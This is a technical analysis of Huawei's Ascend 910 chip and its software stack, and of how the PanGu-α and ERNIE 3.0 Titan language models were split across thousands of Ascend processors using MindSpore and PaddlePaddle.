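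Some of Huawei's published figures for the chip conflict. Liao's slides list its power as 350 W, while the launch statement a few weeks later gives a maximum of 310 W and describes 350 W as the original plan. TechInsights attributes 310 W to the chip and 350 W to the complete accelerator card. The slides also list two different bandwidths for the high-bandwidth memory, 1 TB/s and 1.2 TB/s, and two for L2, 3 TB/s and 4 TB/s.

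Peak speed also varies between versions of the chip. CSET found first-generation versions with 30 to 32 active cores and a top speed of 320 TFLOP/s. Reaching that speed with all 32 cores would require a clock of about 1.2 GHz. The chip that Xue's group tested at Peng Cheng had 32 cores running at 1 GHz, so 256 TFLOP/s is probably the right figure for the chips in the laboratory's machine.

The chip's measured lead over the V100 was much smaller than its specifications suggest. At the launch, Huawei said that the Ascend 910 with MindSpore trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, about twice as fast as other mainstream cards with Google's TensorFlow. TechInsights later compared Huawei's published results with Nvidia's and found that a single Ascend 910 was only 9% faster than a single V100 on ResNet-50 and about 25% faster on BERT-base, a small language model. With 512 chips, its lead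 on ResNet-50 was 32%, and it reached about 90% of the A100's speed. Huawei ran all of its tests with its own software and published few other results. The networks tested all have far fewer than 200 billion parameters.

### What CANN does

CANN turns a model written in a framework into the transfers and multiplications described above. It does this using operators, each of which performs one kind of calculation, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalisation. Huawei supplies a library of operators, and programmers can add their own.

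Liao and colleagues describe three ways to write an operator. Experts can control the parallel units directly in a form of C. With a tool called TIK, programmers write ordinary loops and mark those that can run as parallel threads. At the highest level, programmers give TBE a mathematical description of the operator, and its compiler generates the loops. There can be millions of valid ways to divide one calculation into tiles and order them, and the choice determines how often the core can reuse its data. The compiler has to find one that allows frequent reuse, because the cube can consume data about 2,000 times as fast as the high-bandwidth memory can deliver it.

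A framework can use these operators in two ways. In whole-graph execution, it passes the complete sequence of operations for a training step to Huawei's Graph Engine, which prepares all of it before the run starts. It can also call operators one at a time through the Ascend Computing Language, a C programming interface.

Whole-graph execution lets the software merge neighbouring operators. In PanGu-α's feed-forward layers, for example, a matrix multiplication produces 134 MB of results per sequence, which then go through an activation function. If the two operators ran separately, they would write those results to high-bandwidth memory and read them back, which takes about 0.22 milliseconds. A merged operator applies the function while the results are still in the core. The multiplication takes at least 8.6 milliseconds, so merging saves under 3%, but a training step contains many such pairs.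 The software can also plan memory use in advance, and the host no longer has to start each operator individually.

Direct calls suit programs whose operations change from step to step, and they make errors easier to find because the operators run one by one. However, they create more work for the host and leave fewer chances to merge operators.

In either case, the compiled operators go to the scheduler on the chip. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) describes this scheduler as a simple Arm processor that receives the operators from the host and assigns them to the cores.

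Ascend chips communicate using the Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL), Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's NCCL. An all-reduce of one sequence's activations in PanGu-α, about 34 MB, would take at least 0.56 milliseconds among four directly linked chips. It would take 4 milliseconds over the network, with one 100 Gbit/s connection per chip as in Huawei's eight-chip servers.

### The machine in Shenzhen

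Peng Cheng Laboratory ran its Ascend 910s in a machine named Cloud Brain II. Sun's team described runs on up to 1,920 of the laboratory's processors, so the machine had a peak speed of at least 490 petaFLOP/s. If the 2,048 processors used for PanGu-α were part of the same machine, as the laboratory's role in that project suggests, the minimum rises to 524 petaFLOP/s.

Huawei had planned for clusters of this size from the start. The 2019 slides show one with 2,048 chips, in servers that each hold eight chips and draw 6 kilowatts, which works out to 256 servers and about 1.5 megawatts. The cluster's 65 TB of high-bandwidth memory is about 20 times what a model the size of PanGu-α needs for its weights, gradients and optimiser state. TechInsights describes Huawei's largest cluster product of the period, the Atlas 900, as having up to 4,096 nodes. If each node is one chip, as in the slides, the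 Atlas 900 could reach just over one exaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁸ operations per second.

Huawei and Baidu partnered with the laboratory, and Yonghong Tian of Peng Cheng is the last author on the PanGu-α paper. Companies without such a partnership could rent Ascend 910s through Huawei's cloud service. The laboratory's researchers kept working with the chip for years. Tian was also a senior member of Xue's group, which published its matrix software in 2025.

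### How much of the chip was Chinese

HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, designed the Ascend 910 and the architecture of its Da Vinci cores. The compute die also contains 16 general-purpose processor cores that follow a standard from the British company Arm. Huawei took these from its Kunpeng 920 server processor. They can run an operating system on the chip, but the Da Vinci cores do the matrix arithmetic.

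Huawei probably designed the chip with Western software. The German research institute MERICS wrote in 2025, in *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, that Chinese AI chip designers still depended on Western design software, though Huawei was leading an effort to replace it. MERICS was describing the industry rather than this chip, but if the industry still relied on such software in 2025, Huawei is unlikely to have managed without it in 2019.

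Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made the compute die. The best evidence is the *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, for which TechInsights examined a chip from one of Huawei's accelerator cards and identified TSMC's N7+ process, an improved version of its 7 nm technology. CSET also names TSMC and a 7 nm process. The input and output die used an older process, 16 nm according to CSET.

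The manufacturing tools were foreign too. The N7+ process prints some of the chip's layers with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for that. TSMC's factories also depended on American technology, so the United States was able to stop them from supplying Huawei in 2020 with a rule covering goods made abroad with American technology or software.

CSET and TechInsights identify the memory as HBM2, the second generation of high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, lists the faster HBM2E, but the bandwidth of 307 GB/s per stack matches the HBM2 standard. The maker of the memory is less certain. It was almost certainly foreign, since MERICS wrote in 2025 that high-bandwidth memory could not yet be sourced in China. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are the most likely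 suppliers. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* reports that TechInsights found memory from both in the much later Ascend 910C, but that doesn't establish who supplied the memory for the original chip.

TSMC could make the Ascend 910 for Huawei for only about a year after the chip's launch. The United States announced its restrictions in May 2020 with a 120-day grace period. According to Wccftech's *TSMC Breaks Silence On Reports It Shipped Advanced AI Chips*, TSMC had until 14 September to ship orders placed before 15 May. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

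Some of TSMC's later production nevertheless reached Huawei through shell companies. Tom's Hardware quotes a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, in which government officials put the number at more than 2 million compute dies. The think tank says the dies were for the 910B, but Tom's Hardware says they were original Ascend 910 dies, which TSMC made again in 2023 and 2024. Either way, they came too late for the models of 2021.

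When Zeng's team presented PanGu-α in April 2021, Huawei had had no lawful source of new Ascend 910 compute dies for seven months. "Domestic" in 2021 therefore meant that a Chinese company had designed the processor and controlled the software that ran on it. Chips already installed in Shenzhen would keep working whatever the US government decided, and Huawei's engineers could keep improving CANN and MindSpore. But China could not yet manufacture the chip, so a laboratory that wanted a larger cluster had to use chips from the stock that TSMC had delivered before the deadline.

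## How PanGu-α was trained with MindSpore

Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction* confirms that PanGu-α was trained entirely on Cloud Brain II, the laboratory's Ascend machine in Shenzhen. Gao (2020), in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides from the same laboratory, lists 4,096 Ascend 910s in the full machine, so PanGu-α started training on half of them, or 2,048 chips. The team had to divide a model that takes up about 3.3 terabytes during training among chips with 32 GB each, and keep all 2,048 busy at once.

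### The model and its query layer

PanGu-α is a decoder like GPT-3, in which each token depends only on the tokens before it. It has 64 layers of width 16,384, each with 128 attention heads. The feed-forward part of each layer widens every token's vector to 65,536 numbers before narrowing it again. The vocabulary has 40,000 tokens.

The main difference from GPT-3 is the top layer, which Zeng and colleagues call the query layer. An attention head turns vectors into queries and keys, and multiplies a query by a key to score how relevant a token is. In an ordinary GPT, the query used to predict the next token comes from the last token of the text so far. In PanGu-α's query layer, it comes from an embedding of the position that the model has to fill next. If the text so far has ten tokens, the query stands for "position eleven", whatever the tenth token happens to be. For one head, the scores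 are

a = p W_q W_kᵀ Hᵀ

where p is the embedding of the next position, W_q and W_k are the head's query and key matrices, and H is the output of the layers below, with one row for each token so far. The product p W_q is a single query of 128 numbers. H W_k contains one key of 128 numbers for each token, so a contains one score for each token.

The rest works as in any other layer. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average information from the tokens. The result passes through a feed-forward network. The model then calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

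Zeng and colleagues say PanGu-α's query layer is meant to "explicitly induce the expected output", but they report no comparison with a model that lacks it, so its benefit is unknown.

The 64 layers probably include the query layer. The original paper lists 32 layers for the 2.6-billion-parameter model and 40 for the 13-billion one. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *panguAlpha pytorch*, a version of these smaller models for Nvidia GPUs, has 31 and 39 ordinary layers respectively, plus a query layer in each. The largest model's size is also consistent with this count, since 64 layers and the embedding tables come to 206.9 billion parameters and the published total is 207.0 billion. A 65th layer would raise the sum to about 210 billion.

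### From a program for one device to a program for many

MindSpore's module for distributed training is called Auto-parallel. The programmer writes the model as if it were to run on a single device, then attaches a sharding strategy to its operators. A strategy is a set of numbers saying how many slices to cut each dimension of each input into. For a multiplication of two matrices,

shard(((2, 1), (1, 4)))

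cuts the rows of the first matrix into two slices and the columns of the second into four. This makes eight pairs of slices, one for each of eight devices.

MindSpore's *Operator-level Parallelism* describes what the framework does with these annotations:

1. It goes through the operators of the forward pass and works out a tensor layout for each input and output, which records which device holds which slice. An operator without a strategy gets plain data parallelism.
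2. It replaces each operator with a version that works on slices and gives the same result overall. If the slices produce only partial results, it adds the communication needed to complete them.
3. It compares the layouts of neighbouring operators. If one operator delivers its output in a different layout from the one the next operator needs, MindSpore inserts a conversion, called tensor redistribution.
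4. It derives the distributed backward pass from the forward pass by automatic differentiation, so the programmer annotates only the forward pass.

All this requires whole-graph execution.

The documentation gives a simple example of redistribution, the product (X × W) × V on four devices. The programmer cuts X into four groups of rows, so each device calculates a quarter of the rows of X × W. For the second multiplication, the programmer cuts V into four groups of columns, so every device needs all the rows of X × W. MindSpore detects the mismatch and inserts an all-gather, in which each device sends its slice to all the others.

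Pipeline parallelism takes even less code. The programmer sets the number of stages and gives each layer a stage number, and MindSpore inserts the operations that send activations from one stage to the next.

### A matrix multiplication on four devices

Zeng and colleagues illustrate sharding with a layer split across four devices. The layer's feed-forward part multiplies an input X by a matrix W, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result Y by a second matrix V to give the output Z.

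To calculate each number in a matrix product, a device multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, term by term, and adds the products. The dimension along which it adds, the columns of the first matrix and the rows of the second, is called the contracted dimension. For the row (1, 2, 3, 4) and the column (5, 6, 7, 8), the products are 5, 12, 21 and 32, and their sum is 70. If one device has the first half of the row and column and a second device has the other half, the first gets 17 and the second gets 53, and they must add these results to get 70.

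The paper's first multiplication avoids this because its strategy, ((2, 1), (1, 2)), splits X into two groups of rows and W into two groups of columns but leaves the contracted dimension whole. Each device has complete rows of X and complete columns of W, so it can compute a finished quarter of the product. The activation function works on one number at a time, so the devices can apply it without exchanging data.

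The second multiplication has the strategy ((2, 2), (2, 1)), which cuts the contracted dimension in two.

| Device | Slices for the first multiplication | Finished block | Slice of V | Partial result | After the all-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X₁, W₁ | Y₁₁ | V₁ | Y₁₁V₁ | Z₁ = Y₁₁V₁ + Y₁₂V₂ |
| B | X₁, W₂ | Y₁₂ | V₂ | Y₁₂V₂ | Z₁ |
| C | X₂, W₁ | Y₂₁ | V₁ | Y₂₁V₁ | Z₂ = Y₂₁V₁ + Y₂₂V₂ |
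| D | X₂, W₂ | Y₂₂ | V₂ | Y₂₂V₂ | Z₂ |

Each entry of Z₁ is a sum, and devices A and B each have half of its terms, so they use an all-reduce to add their two partial sums. C and D do the same for Z₂. A and C work on different parts of the batch and exchange nothing in the forward pass.

Cutting V along the contracted dimension forces the devices to communicate, but cutting it by columns would require more communication. Each device would then need complete rows of Y, which is four times as wide as Z. An all-reduce moves roughly twice as much data per number as an all-gather, so gathering Y would take about twice the traffic of the all-reduce on Z. The devices would also have to gather Z for the next layer.

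The order of the two cuts also matters. Cutting the contracted dimension in the first multiplication would make the inputs to the activation function partial sums, and applying the function to two partial sums and adding the results gives a different number from applying it to the full sum.

MindSpore's *鹏程·盘古模型网络多维度混合并行解析*, a Chinese walk-through of PanGu-α's code, gives the same reason for the second cut, which is to avoid converting layouts between the two multiplications. Attention follows the same pattern. The programmer cuts the query, key and value matrices by columns, which gives each device its own attention heads. The devices compute their heads independently until the output matrix combines them, and an all-reduce follows.

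The normalisation layers have so few weights that each device keeps a full copy. The table of token embeddings is larger, and the programmer can either copy it to each device or split it by rows. PanGu-α's output layer reuses this table to turn the model's final vectors into token probabilities, so the programmer has to split it the same way in both places.

### Fitting the model to 2,048 processors

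For the full model, the team divided the 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages of four layers each. It cut the matrices in each layer into eight slices and the batch into 16. That makes

16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048

processors. One complete copy of the model occupied 128 of them, and there were 16 copies.

Each processor held about 1.6 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimiser state would take 26 GB, leaving 6 GB for everything else. The team also divided the optimiser state among the 16 copies, which by the usual accounting reduces the total to under 8 GB. It recomputed the activations within each layer as well.

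Zeng and colleagues call these methods five-dimensional parallelism. The five are data, tensor, pipeline and optimiser parallelism, and recomputation, which isn't strictly a form of parallelism because it doesn't divide any work.

The next decision was where in the cluster to put each part of the model. In Zeng and colleagues' cluster, the links between racks are even slower than those between servers in the same rack. The three ways of splitting the model need very different amounts of communication, which can be estimated from the model's dimensions. The activations passed between layers take up 34 MB for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each copy of the model processed 128 sequences per step.

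| Split | Each part | Parts are in different | Data to combine or send in one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 8 slices | An eighth of each large matrix | Processors of one server | 69 GB of partial sums per processor |
| Pipeline, 16 stages | Four layers | Servers of one rack | 8.6 GB at each boundary between stages |
| Data and optimiser, 16 copies | 128 sequences and a sixteenth of the optimiser state | Racks | 3.2 GB of gradients per processor |

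Tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces per layer for each sequence, or about 2,000 per step for four layers and 128 sequences, and recomputation repeats some of them. The calculation has to wait for each one because the next operator needs the sum. The 2,000 all-reduces take 1.1 seconds over direct links, at 0.56 milliseconds each, and 8 seconds over the network, at 4 milliseconds each. The arithmetic for the same step takes 6.6 seconds at the chip's peak speed. All-reduces between servers would therefore have more than doubled the length of a step, even with processors running at peak speed.

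Communication inside the server probably took more than 1.1 seconds, because only four Ascend 910s can connect directly to one another. Part of every eight-way all-reduce had to take a slower path between two groups of four.

Pipeline stages exchange much less data, even counting the gradients sent back, so the stages of one copy of the model could be on different servers in a rack.

Data parallelism was used across racks, where the links were slowest, because it combines gradients only once per step and no layer has to wait for the result. Once the backward pass has finished a layer, the copies of the model can start combining that layer's gradients while the processors work on the next. The network in Shenzhen also suited this traffic. Gao reports that the designers raised the cluster's convergence ratio from 0.5 to 1.0, so the connections leading out of a group of servers could carry as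 much as those within it.

Under this plan, each rack holds a full copy of the model on 16 servers with eight processors each. At 6 kilowatts per server, as in Huawei's 2019 design, a rack would draw about 96 kilowatts, so "rack" in the paper may mean a group of neighbouring cabinets that share a switch.

The pipeline also left processors idle some of the time. Idle time is lowest when each copy of the model sends its 128 sequences through the 16 stages one at a time, and even then it is 15/128, or about 12%, of useful computing time. Using fewer stages with the same batch would hardly have helped, because the freed processors would run more copies and each copy would have fewer sequences. With eight stages, there would be 32 copies with 64 sequences each, and idle time would still be 7/64, or about 11%.

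### Half the processors leave

Zeng and colleagues don't describe how they rearranged the model when they moved 1,024 of the processors to other experiments partway through. Their training settings list a batch of 2,048 sequences for the first 130,000 steps and 1,024 sequences for the next 130,000, and the change in batch size probably marks the switch. If so, the simplest explanation is that the team removed eight of the 16 copies:

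16 × 8 × 8 = 1,024

Each remaining copy of the model would still process 128 sequences per step, with the same layers on each server and the same idle time. Each processor's share of the optimiser state would double, adding only about 1.2 GB. A step would take about as long but process half as many tokens.

This is an advantage of putting whole copies in separate racks, since removing a pipeline stage or a tensor slice would have meant splitting the weights again for every processor. Peng Cheng Laboratory distributes the smaller PanGu-α models with a strategy file, which records how the weights were split so that another program can load the pieces correctly.

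Partway through training PanGu-α, the team gave up half of its computing power for other work on the same machine, even though the model was the laboratory's best-known project and the training loss was still falling when the run ended. This suggests that even a large domestic cluster had too little capacity for all the work planned on it.

### What people still had to decide

According to MindSpore's own walk-through, the PanGu-α training script uses the semi-automatic parallel mode, in which the user chooses a strategy and the framework carries it out. The team chose the number of stages and copies, assigned the layers to stages, decided how to split the operators, and configured recomputation. Peng Cheng Laboratory's description of MindSpore as the industry's first framework with "fully automatic parallelism" is therefore an exaggeration for PanGu-α.

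Zeng and colleagues list a cost model and a search algorithm covering all the dimensions of parallelism as future work. The laboratory's description also includes heterogeneous parallelism, which moves some data and calculations to the host's general-purpose processor, among MindSpore's existing techniques, but the paper lists it as future work too.

The choice is hard to automate because there are so many possibilities. There are 78 ways to divide 2,048 into a pipeline, a tensor and a data factor, and each way allows many different cuts for each operator. A cut that is fast for one operator may require a slow redistribution before the next.

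MindSpore's *Sharding Propagation* describes a partial solution. The programmer annotates a few operators, and MindSpore lists the possible strategies for their neighbours. It calculates the redistribution overhead of each strategy, picks the one with the least, and moves outwards through the model. In the documentation's example, the programmer annotates only the first multiplication of a small feed-forward network on eight devices. MindSpore then finds the same arrangement as in PanGu-α, with the second matrix cut along the contracted dimension and an all-reduce among devices 0 to 3.

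MindSpore also communicates more data than necessary in this example. The all-reduce gives every device the full sum for its rows, but the strategy MindSpore chose for the next operator needs only a quarter of the columns on each device. MindSpore therefore inserts an instruction to discard the rest. A reduce-scatter would have given each device only its own part of the sum, with about half the traffic.

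MindSpore's cost model measures redistribution by the number of bytes each device sends. But a byte takes longer to send between racks than within a server, which is the reason for PanGu-α's whole arrangement. *TAPS* (2023), which uses the same device matrices and tensor maps as MindSpore, adds this difference in bandwidth to the cost model.

Other groups were soon working on the wider search. *Alpa* (2022), published nine months after PanGu-α, automates both the splitting of individual operators and the division into pipeline stages. *AutoParallel* (2026) does the operator part for PyTorch by choosing one strategy s for each operator v so as to minimise

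Σ c_comp(v, s_v) + Σ c_redist(s_u, s_v)

The first sum is the computing time of all the operators. The second is the time taken to redistribute data wherever an operator u passes its output to an operator v. The two sums cover the whole model at once, while MindSpore's propagation chooses the layout of one operator after another. Users of *AutoParallel* can still set an operator's layout themselves, which removes it from the search.

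### The missing measurements

Zeng and colleagues write that PanGu-α trained "efficiently" on 2,048 processors but give no utilisation or speed per processor. The abstract of *鹏程·盘古* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022) says the same method scales efficiently to 4,096 processors, also without giving a figure. Narayanan's team at Nvidia published its work on Megatron in the same month as PanGu-α and reported 502 petaFLOP/s on 3,072 A100s with a one-trillion-parameter model, or 52% of peak including the repeated forward pass.

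PanGu-α's design puts a rough upper limit on its utilisation. The pipeline is idle at least 10% of the time, and recomputation takes a quarter of the rest, which limits utilisation to about 67% when calculated with the 6 × N × D rule. If matrix multiplication ran at 77% of peak, as in the later tests at Peng Cheng Laboratory, the limit falls to about 52%. The all-reduces and vector operations would lower it further, by an unknown amount.

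The machine's results in MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark, are of little help in judging how well it trained PanGu-α. Gao's slides show that 1,024 Ascend 910s trained ResNet-50 in 0.65 minutes, against 0.58 minutes for 1,024 A100s. With 256 processors the Ascend machine took 1.75 minutes, so four times as many processors made it 2.7 times as fast. But ResNet-50 fits easily on one chip, so the test measures data parallelism on a very short run and involves none of the tensor-parallel and pipeline-parallel communication that PanGu-α required.

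The paper also gives no information on failures. All the processors in such a run must finish each step together, so one broken chip or link can stop all 2,048 until the team restarts from a saved copy. The failure rate would be a good measure of how mature the Ascend hardware and software were in 2021.

### PanGu-α and Megatron

Most of the ideas behind PanGu-α's training were also in use on Nvidia GPUs. *Megatron-LM* had introduced the same two splits in 2019. Narayanan's team likewise kept tensor parallelism within each server, used pipeline parallelism between servers and combined both with data parallelism. Zeng and colleagues cite *Megatron-LM* among the earlier work on splitting operators, and credit ZeRO for dividing the optimiser state.

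Megatron provides special versions of the transformer's layers that already contain the necessary all-reduces. This works very well for transformers, but someone who invents a new kind of layer has to work out its communication by hand. In MindSpore, the programmer changes the numbers in the annotations that describe how tensors are split, and the compiler adds the necessary communication operations. This approach was not entirely new, since Mesh-TensorFlow had offered a general language for describing such splits in 2018.

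MindSpore's approach works only for operators whose distributed versions MindSpore already supports, and its basic annotations specify the number of slices but not which device gets each one. Huawei later added a second notation for assigning slices to devices. PanGu-α didn't need it, because its tensor slices went to neighbouring processors in the same server.

Peng Cheng Laboratory used Megatron to build a version of the smaller PanGu-α models for Nvidia GPUs. It lists the main work as converting the model files, adding the query layer and changing how the software splits the model, which shows how much MindSpore and Megatron have in common.

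## How ERNIE 3.0 Titan was trained on two kinds of processor

The PanGu-α team wrote its model for the Ascend from the start, whereas Baidu already used PaddlePaddle to train models on its own V100s and had to make the framework run well on Peng Cheng Laboratory's Ascend 910s too. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Wang, Sun and colleagues describe what slowed the model down on the Ascend and how they dealt with it. Zeng and colleagues give no such account for PanGu-α.

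### Unusually wide feed-forward layers

Every text passes through Titan's 48 large shared layers. Their output then goes to one of two small task-specific modules, one for understanding text and one for generating it, each with 12 layers of width 768. The shared layers are half as many as GPT-3's layers and have the same width, 12,288, but their feed-forward part widens each token's vector to 196,608 numbers, four times as many as in GPT-3.

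The feed-forward part contains most of the model's parameters. In each of the 48 large layers, its two matrices have 4.83 billion parameters, while the four attention matrices have 0.60 billion. These layers total 260.9 billion parameters, and the 24 small layers add about 0.17 billion.

Wang's team chose this shape to limit the size of the output embedding, the table that turns the model's final vectors into token probabilities. The table grows with the width of the layers, and the team found that a larger width would make it hard to fit on one machine with eight 32 GB cards. A wider feed-forward part adds parameters without enlarging the table. With a feed-forward part of the usual proportions, 48 layers would have needed a width of about 21,300 to reach the same number of parameters, and the table would have been 73% larger.

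The table's weights don't fully explain the limit. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, as in PanGu-α, even the larger table would take up about 14 GB of the eight cards' 256 GB during training. Unless Titan's vocabulary was far bigger, other data on those cards must have used most of the space.

The wide feed-forward part also reduces communication. In tensor parallelism, the amount of data the chips exchange per token is proportional to the layer's width and doesn't depend on the inner width of the feed-forward part. The chips therefore exchange about 42% less data for each of Titan's layers than for a layer with the same number of parameters and the usual proportions. This helps on the Ascend 910, whose links are slower than the V100's.

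### How PaddlePaddle divides a model

At 16 bytes per parameter, Titan takes up about 4.2 terabytes of memory during training, enough to fill 131 chips with 32 GB each. Wang and colleagues spread the training across chips using data, tensor and pipeline parallelism, plus sharded data parallelism, PaddlePaddle's version of ZeRO's optimiser sharding. They call the combination 4D hybrid parallelism. Zeng's team used the same four methods for PanGu-α.

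Ao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle*, describe the software behind this. As in MindSpore, each tensor carries a description of how to cut it, and the framework inserts the communication that the cuts make necessary. PaddlePaddle's description has four parts:

- the arrangement of the processes that share the tensor, for example two rows of two
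- which dimension of the tensor is cut along which dimension of that arrangement
- the size of each slice, so that slices can be unequal
- the physical device that holds each slice

The last part is separate from the other three, so an engineer can cut a model once and then place the slices on a cluster of V100s or a cluster of Ascends, or try several placements on the same machine.

To compare placements, the framework uses a description of the cluster that lists the speed and memory of every device and the bandwidth and latency of every link. A cost model then estimates how long a training step would take and its peak memory use. For calculations, the model uses times that engineers have measured on the actual device, because the same multiplication can run at very different speeds on different chips. Measuring communication in the same way would occupy the whole cluster for a long time,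 so the model calculates communication times from the message size and the bandwidth and latency of the links. It then simulates the order of execution and adds up the times along the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before it.

### Adapting to the Ascend

Wang and colleagues found that the Ascend was slow to start small operations, worked poorly with tensors of changing shape, and depended on software Huawei was revising quickly. It performed best in pure FP16, in which nearly all operations use 16-bit numbers.

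Slow starts matter more when each operation does less work. In one of Titan's large layers, the first feed-forward multiplication for a sequence of 512 tokens takes 1.2 milliseconds on eight Ascend 910s at peak speed. The same step in a small task-specific layer takes 9 microseconds on a single chip. If starting each operation took a hypothetical 50 microseconds, the large multiplication would take 4% longer, while the small one would take more than six times as long. A small layer also contains as many separate operations as a large one.

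Tensors that change shape cause a different problem. In masked-word training, for instance, the number of hidden words can vary from batch to batch, which changes the size of the tensors that hold them. Huawei's compiler divides a calculation into tiles to suit a particular shape, so it may have to prepare the calculation again for a new shape. The team converted changing shapes to fixed ones. Programmers usually do this by filling the unused space with dummy values and ignoring the results, which adds some unnecessary arithmetic but lets the chip reuse the same compiled program.

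PaddlePaddle called Huawei's operators directly through the Ascend Computing Language instead of passing whole graphs to CANN's Graph Engine. Baidu's engineers therefore kept control of the order of execution and depended on fewer of Huawei's components, which probably helped while the software was changing quickly. But the host still has to start each operator, so direct calls can't remove the time spent starting a long series of small operators.

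The chip's matrix units multiply only 16-bit numbers, which makes pure FP16 a good fit. Ordinary mixed precision switches some operations to 32 bits, and each switch adds a small conversion operation. Pure FP16 avoids most of these conversions. The optimiser can still keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, so the small updates at each step are not lost.

Baidu has continued to support training on Ascend processors. According to its quick-start guide for ERNIE 4.5, a much later model with 300 billion parameters, fine-tuning the whole model on Ascend takes at least 128 cards with 64 GB of memory each. With so few cards, the optimiser state has to be stored in the host's memory. Baidu had tested the procedure only on Ascend servers with x86 host processors, not on those with Arm processors.

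### The cost of a layout made for GPUs

Changing which processors hold which layers was the most effective of the remedies measured in the two papers. The team first ran Titan on Ascend processors with a layout that Ao and colleagues label "Same as GPUs", then with one designed for them. Both tests used four copies of the model and batches of 2,048 sequences.

| | Layout made for GPUs | Layout made for the Ascend |
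|---|---|---|
| Processors per copy of the model | 392 | 480 |
| Processors for four copies | 1,568 | 1,920 |
| Likely pipeline stages, with eight processors each | 49 | 60 |
| Likely stages for the small task-specific layers | 1 | 12 |
| Relative throughput | 1 | 2.17 |
| Relative throughput per processor | 1 | 1.77 |

The new layout used 22.4% more processors and finished each batch 2.17 times as fast, a speedup of 1.77 times per processor. With a single copy of the model, the total speedup was 2.19 times, or 1.79 times per processor.

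The numbers of stages are inferred from the processor counts. The count of 392 is 8 × 49, which would fit one server for each of the 48 large layers and one more for all the small layers. The count of 480 is 8 × 60, which would fit 48 servers for the large layers and 12 for the small ones, with each of those 12 holding one layer from each module. Ao and colleagues attribute the difference between GPUs and Ascends to the small last layers, which supports this reading.

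A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage. On GPUs, putting all the small layers on one server makes sense because together they have only about 3% as many parameters as one large layer. On the Ascend, that server had to start hundreds of small operations for every portion of the batch, and the other 48 servers waited for it. If the processors handled one sequence at a time, the measured gain implies that the slowest stage took about 2.2 times as long in the old layout as in the new one.

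Even the better layout was wasteful. If the inference is right, 12 of every 60 servers held only small layers, so a fifth of the processors did less than 0.1% of the matrix arithmetic. Filling and emptying the pipeline would have wasted at least another 10% of the time. These two losses limit utilisation to about 72% of peak, before counting communication or slow operations. The small task-specific modules that Titan inherited from ERNIE 3.0 therefore wasted much more processor time on one kind of chip than on the other.

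The unsuitable default cut each processor's output by 44%. An engineer who ported the model without changing the default would have had a program that ran correctly, and might have concluded that the Ascend was a slow chip.

The experiment does not compare the Ascend with the V100, since both layouts ran on Ascends and neither paper gives Titan's speed on V100s. The results are also relative, with no figures in FLOP per second. Ao and colleagues report such figures for V100s, but for a different model, a GPT with 146 billion parameters. On 512 V100s, it ran at 60.8 TFLOP/s per chip, or 49% of peak.

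These numbers give a rough idea of how much layout can matter. If Titan's better layout had also reached 49% of peak, each Ascend would have delivered about 125 TFLOP/s, twice as much as a V100 in the GPT test. The default layout would have reduced that to about 70 TFLOP/s, removing most of the Ascend's theoretical advantage over the V100.

It is unclear how much of the new layout the software produced. Ao and colleagues credit PaddlePaddle's resource-aware training, but they do not show that its planner found the layout without help. Measured operator times are the right input for such a search, since a FLOP count would have suggested that the small layers took almost no time.

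### Scaling and hardware faults

With the new layout, Titan reached 91.7% weak scaling on 1,920 processors. Weak scaling measures how processing speed changes when the batch grows along with the number of processors. At 100%, four copies of the model would process four times as much text per second as one. If the baseline was a single copy on 480 processors, four copies processed about 3.67 times as much.

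The default layout scaled at least as well. Its disadvantage was slightly larger with one copy (2.19) than with four (2.17), which implies weak scaling of about 92.5%. A layout can therefore scale well while using each chip poorly, because time lost inside each copy cancels out of the scaling ratio. The 8% shortfall from perfect scaling comes mostly from coordinating the copies.

Wang and colleagues also had to deal with hardware faults and relied on PaddlePaddle's fault tolerance to keep training going. As Ao and colleagues describe it, the framework saves the state of a run in three ways. A process that catches an error saves its state before shutting down. Each device makes frequent backups in memory, from which a run can partly recover quickly. At longer intervals, all devices write a full snapshot to permanent storage.

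A full snapshot of Titan's 32-bit weights and Adam state is about 3.1 terabytes. PaddlePaddle reduces the load by having each device save only its own part of the model, and devices with identical parts take turns saving them. Saving also runs in the background while training continues.

When a device fails, the framework can replace it with a spare and keep the layout unchanged. If there is no spare, it can divide the model again among the remaining devices. This method, called elastic training, also works when other jobs need some of the processors, as happened to PanGu-α. The saved weights may then need converting to the new layout, and the engineers may have to adjust the batch size and learning rate.

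In a one-month trial on Baidu's production systems, fault tolerance reduced the number of failed long jobs by 34.49%. The trial covered the company's jobs in general, so this figure does not show how often Titan's processors failed or how much time was lost to faults.

### One joined run or separate runs

Wang and colleagues write that Titan was still in training when they published, but they don't explain how they divided the work between Baidu's V100s and the laboratory's Ascends. The two clusters could have run together as one machine in a single training run, or separately, either one after the other on the same model or on different experiments.

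The companion paper does not settle the matter. All of its Titan measurements come from Ascend processors. Its abstract mentions training on "thousands of AI processors", but the largest configuration listed in the paper has 1,920. PaddlePaddle could describe a model spread over several clusters with different chips, so Baidu clearly had such training in mind, but the framework still used a different communication library for each kind of hardware. Ao and colleagues left a common interface for future work and expected it to make the resources of different organisations much easier to use.

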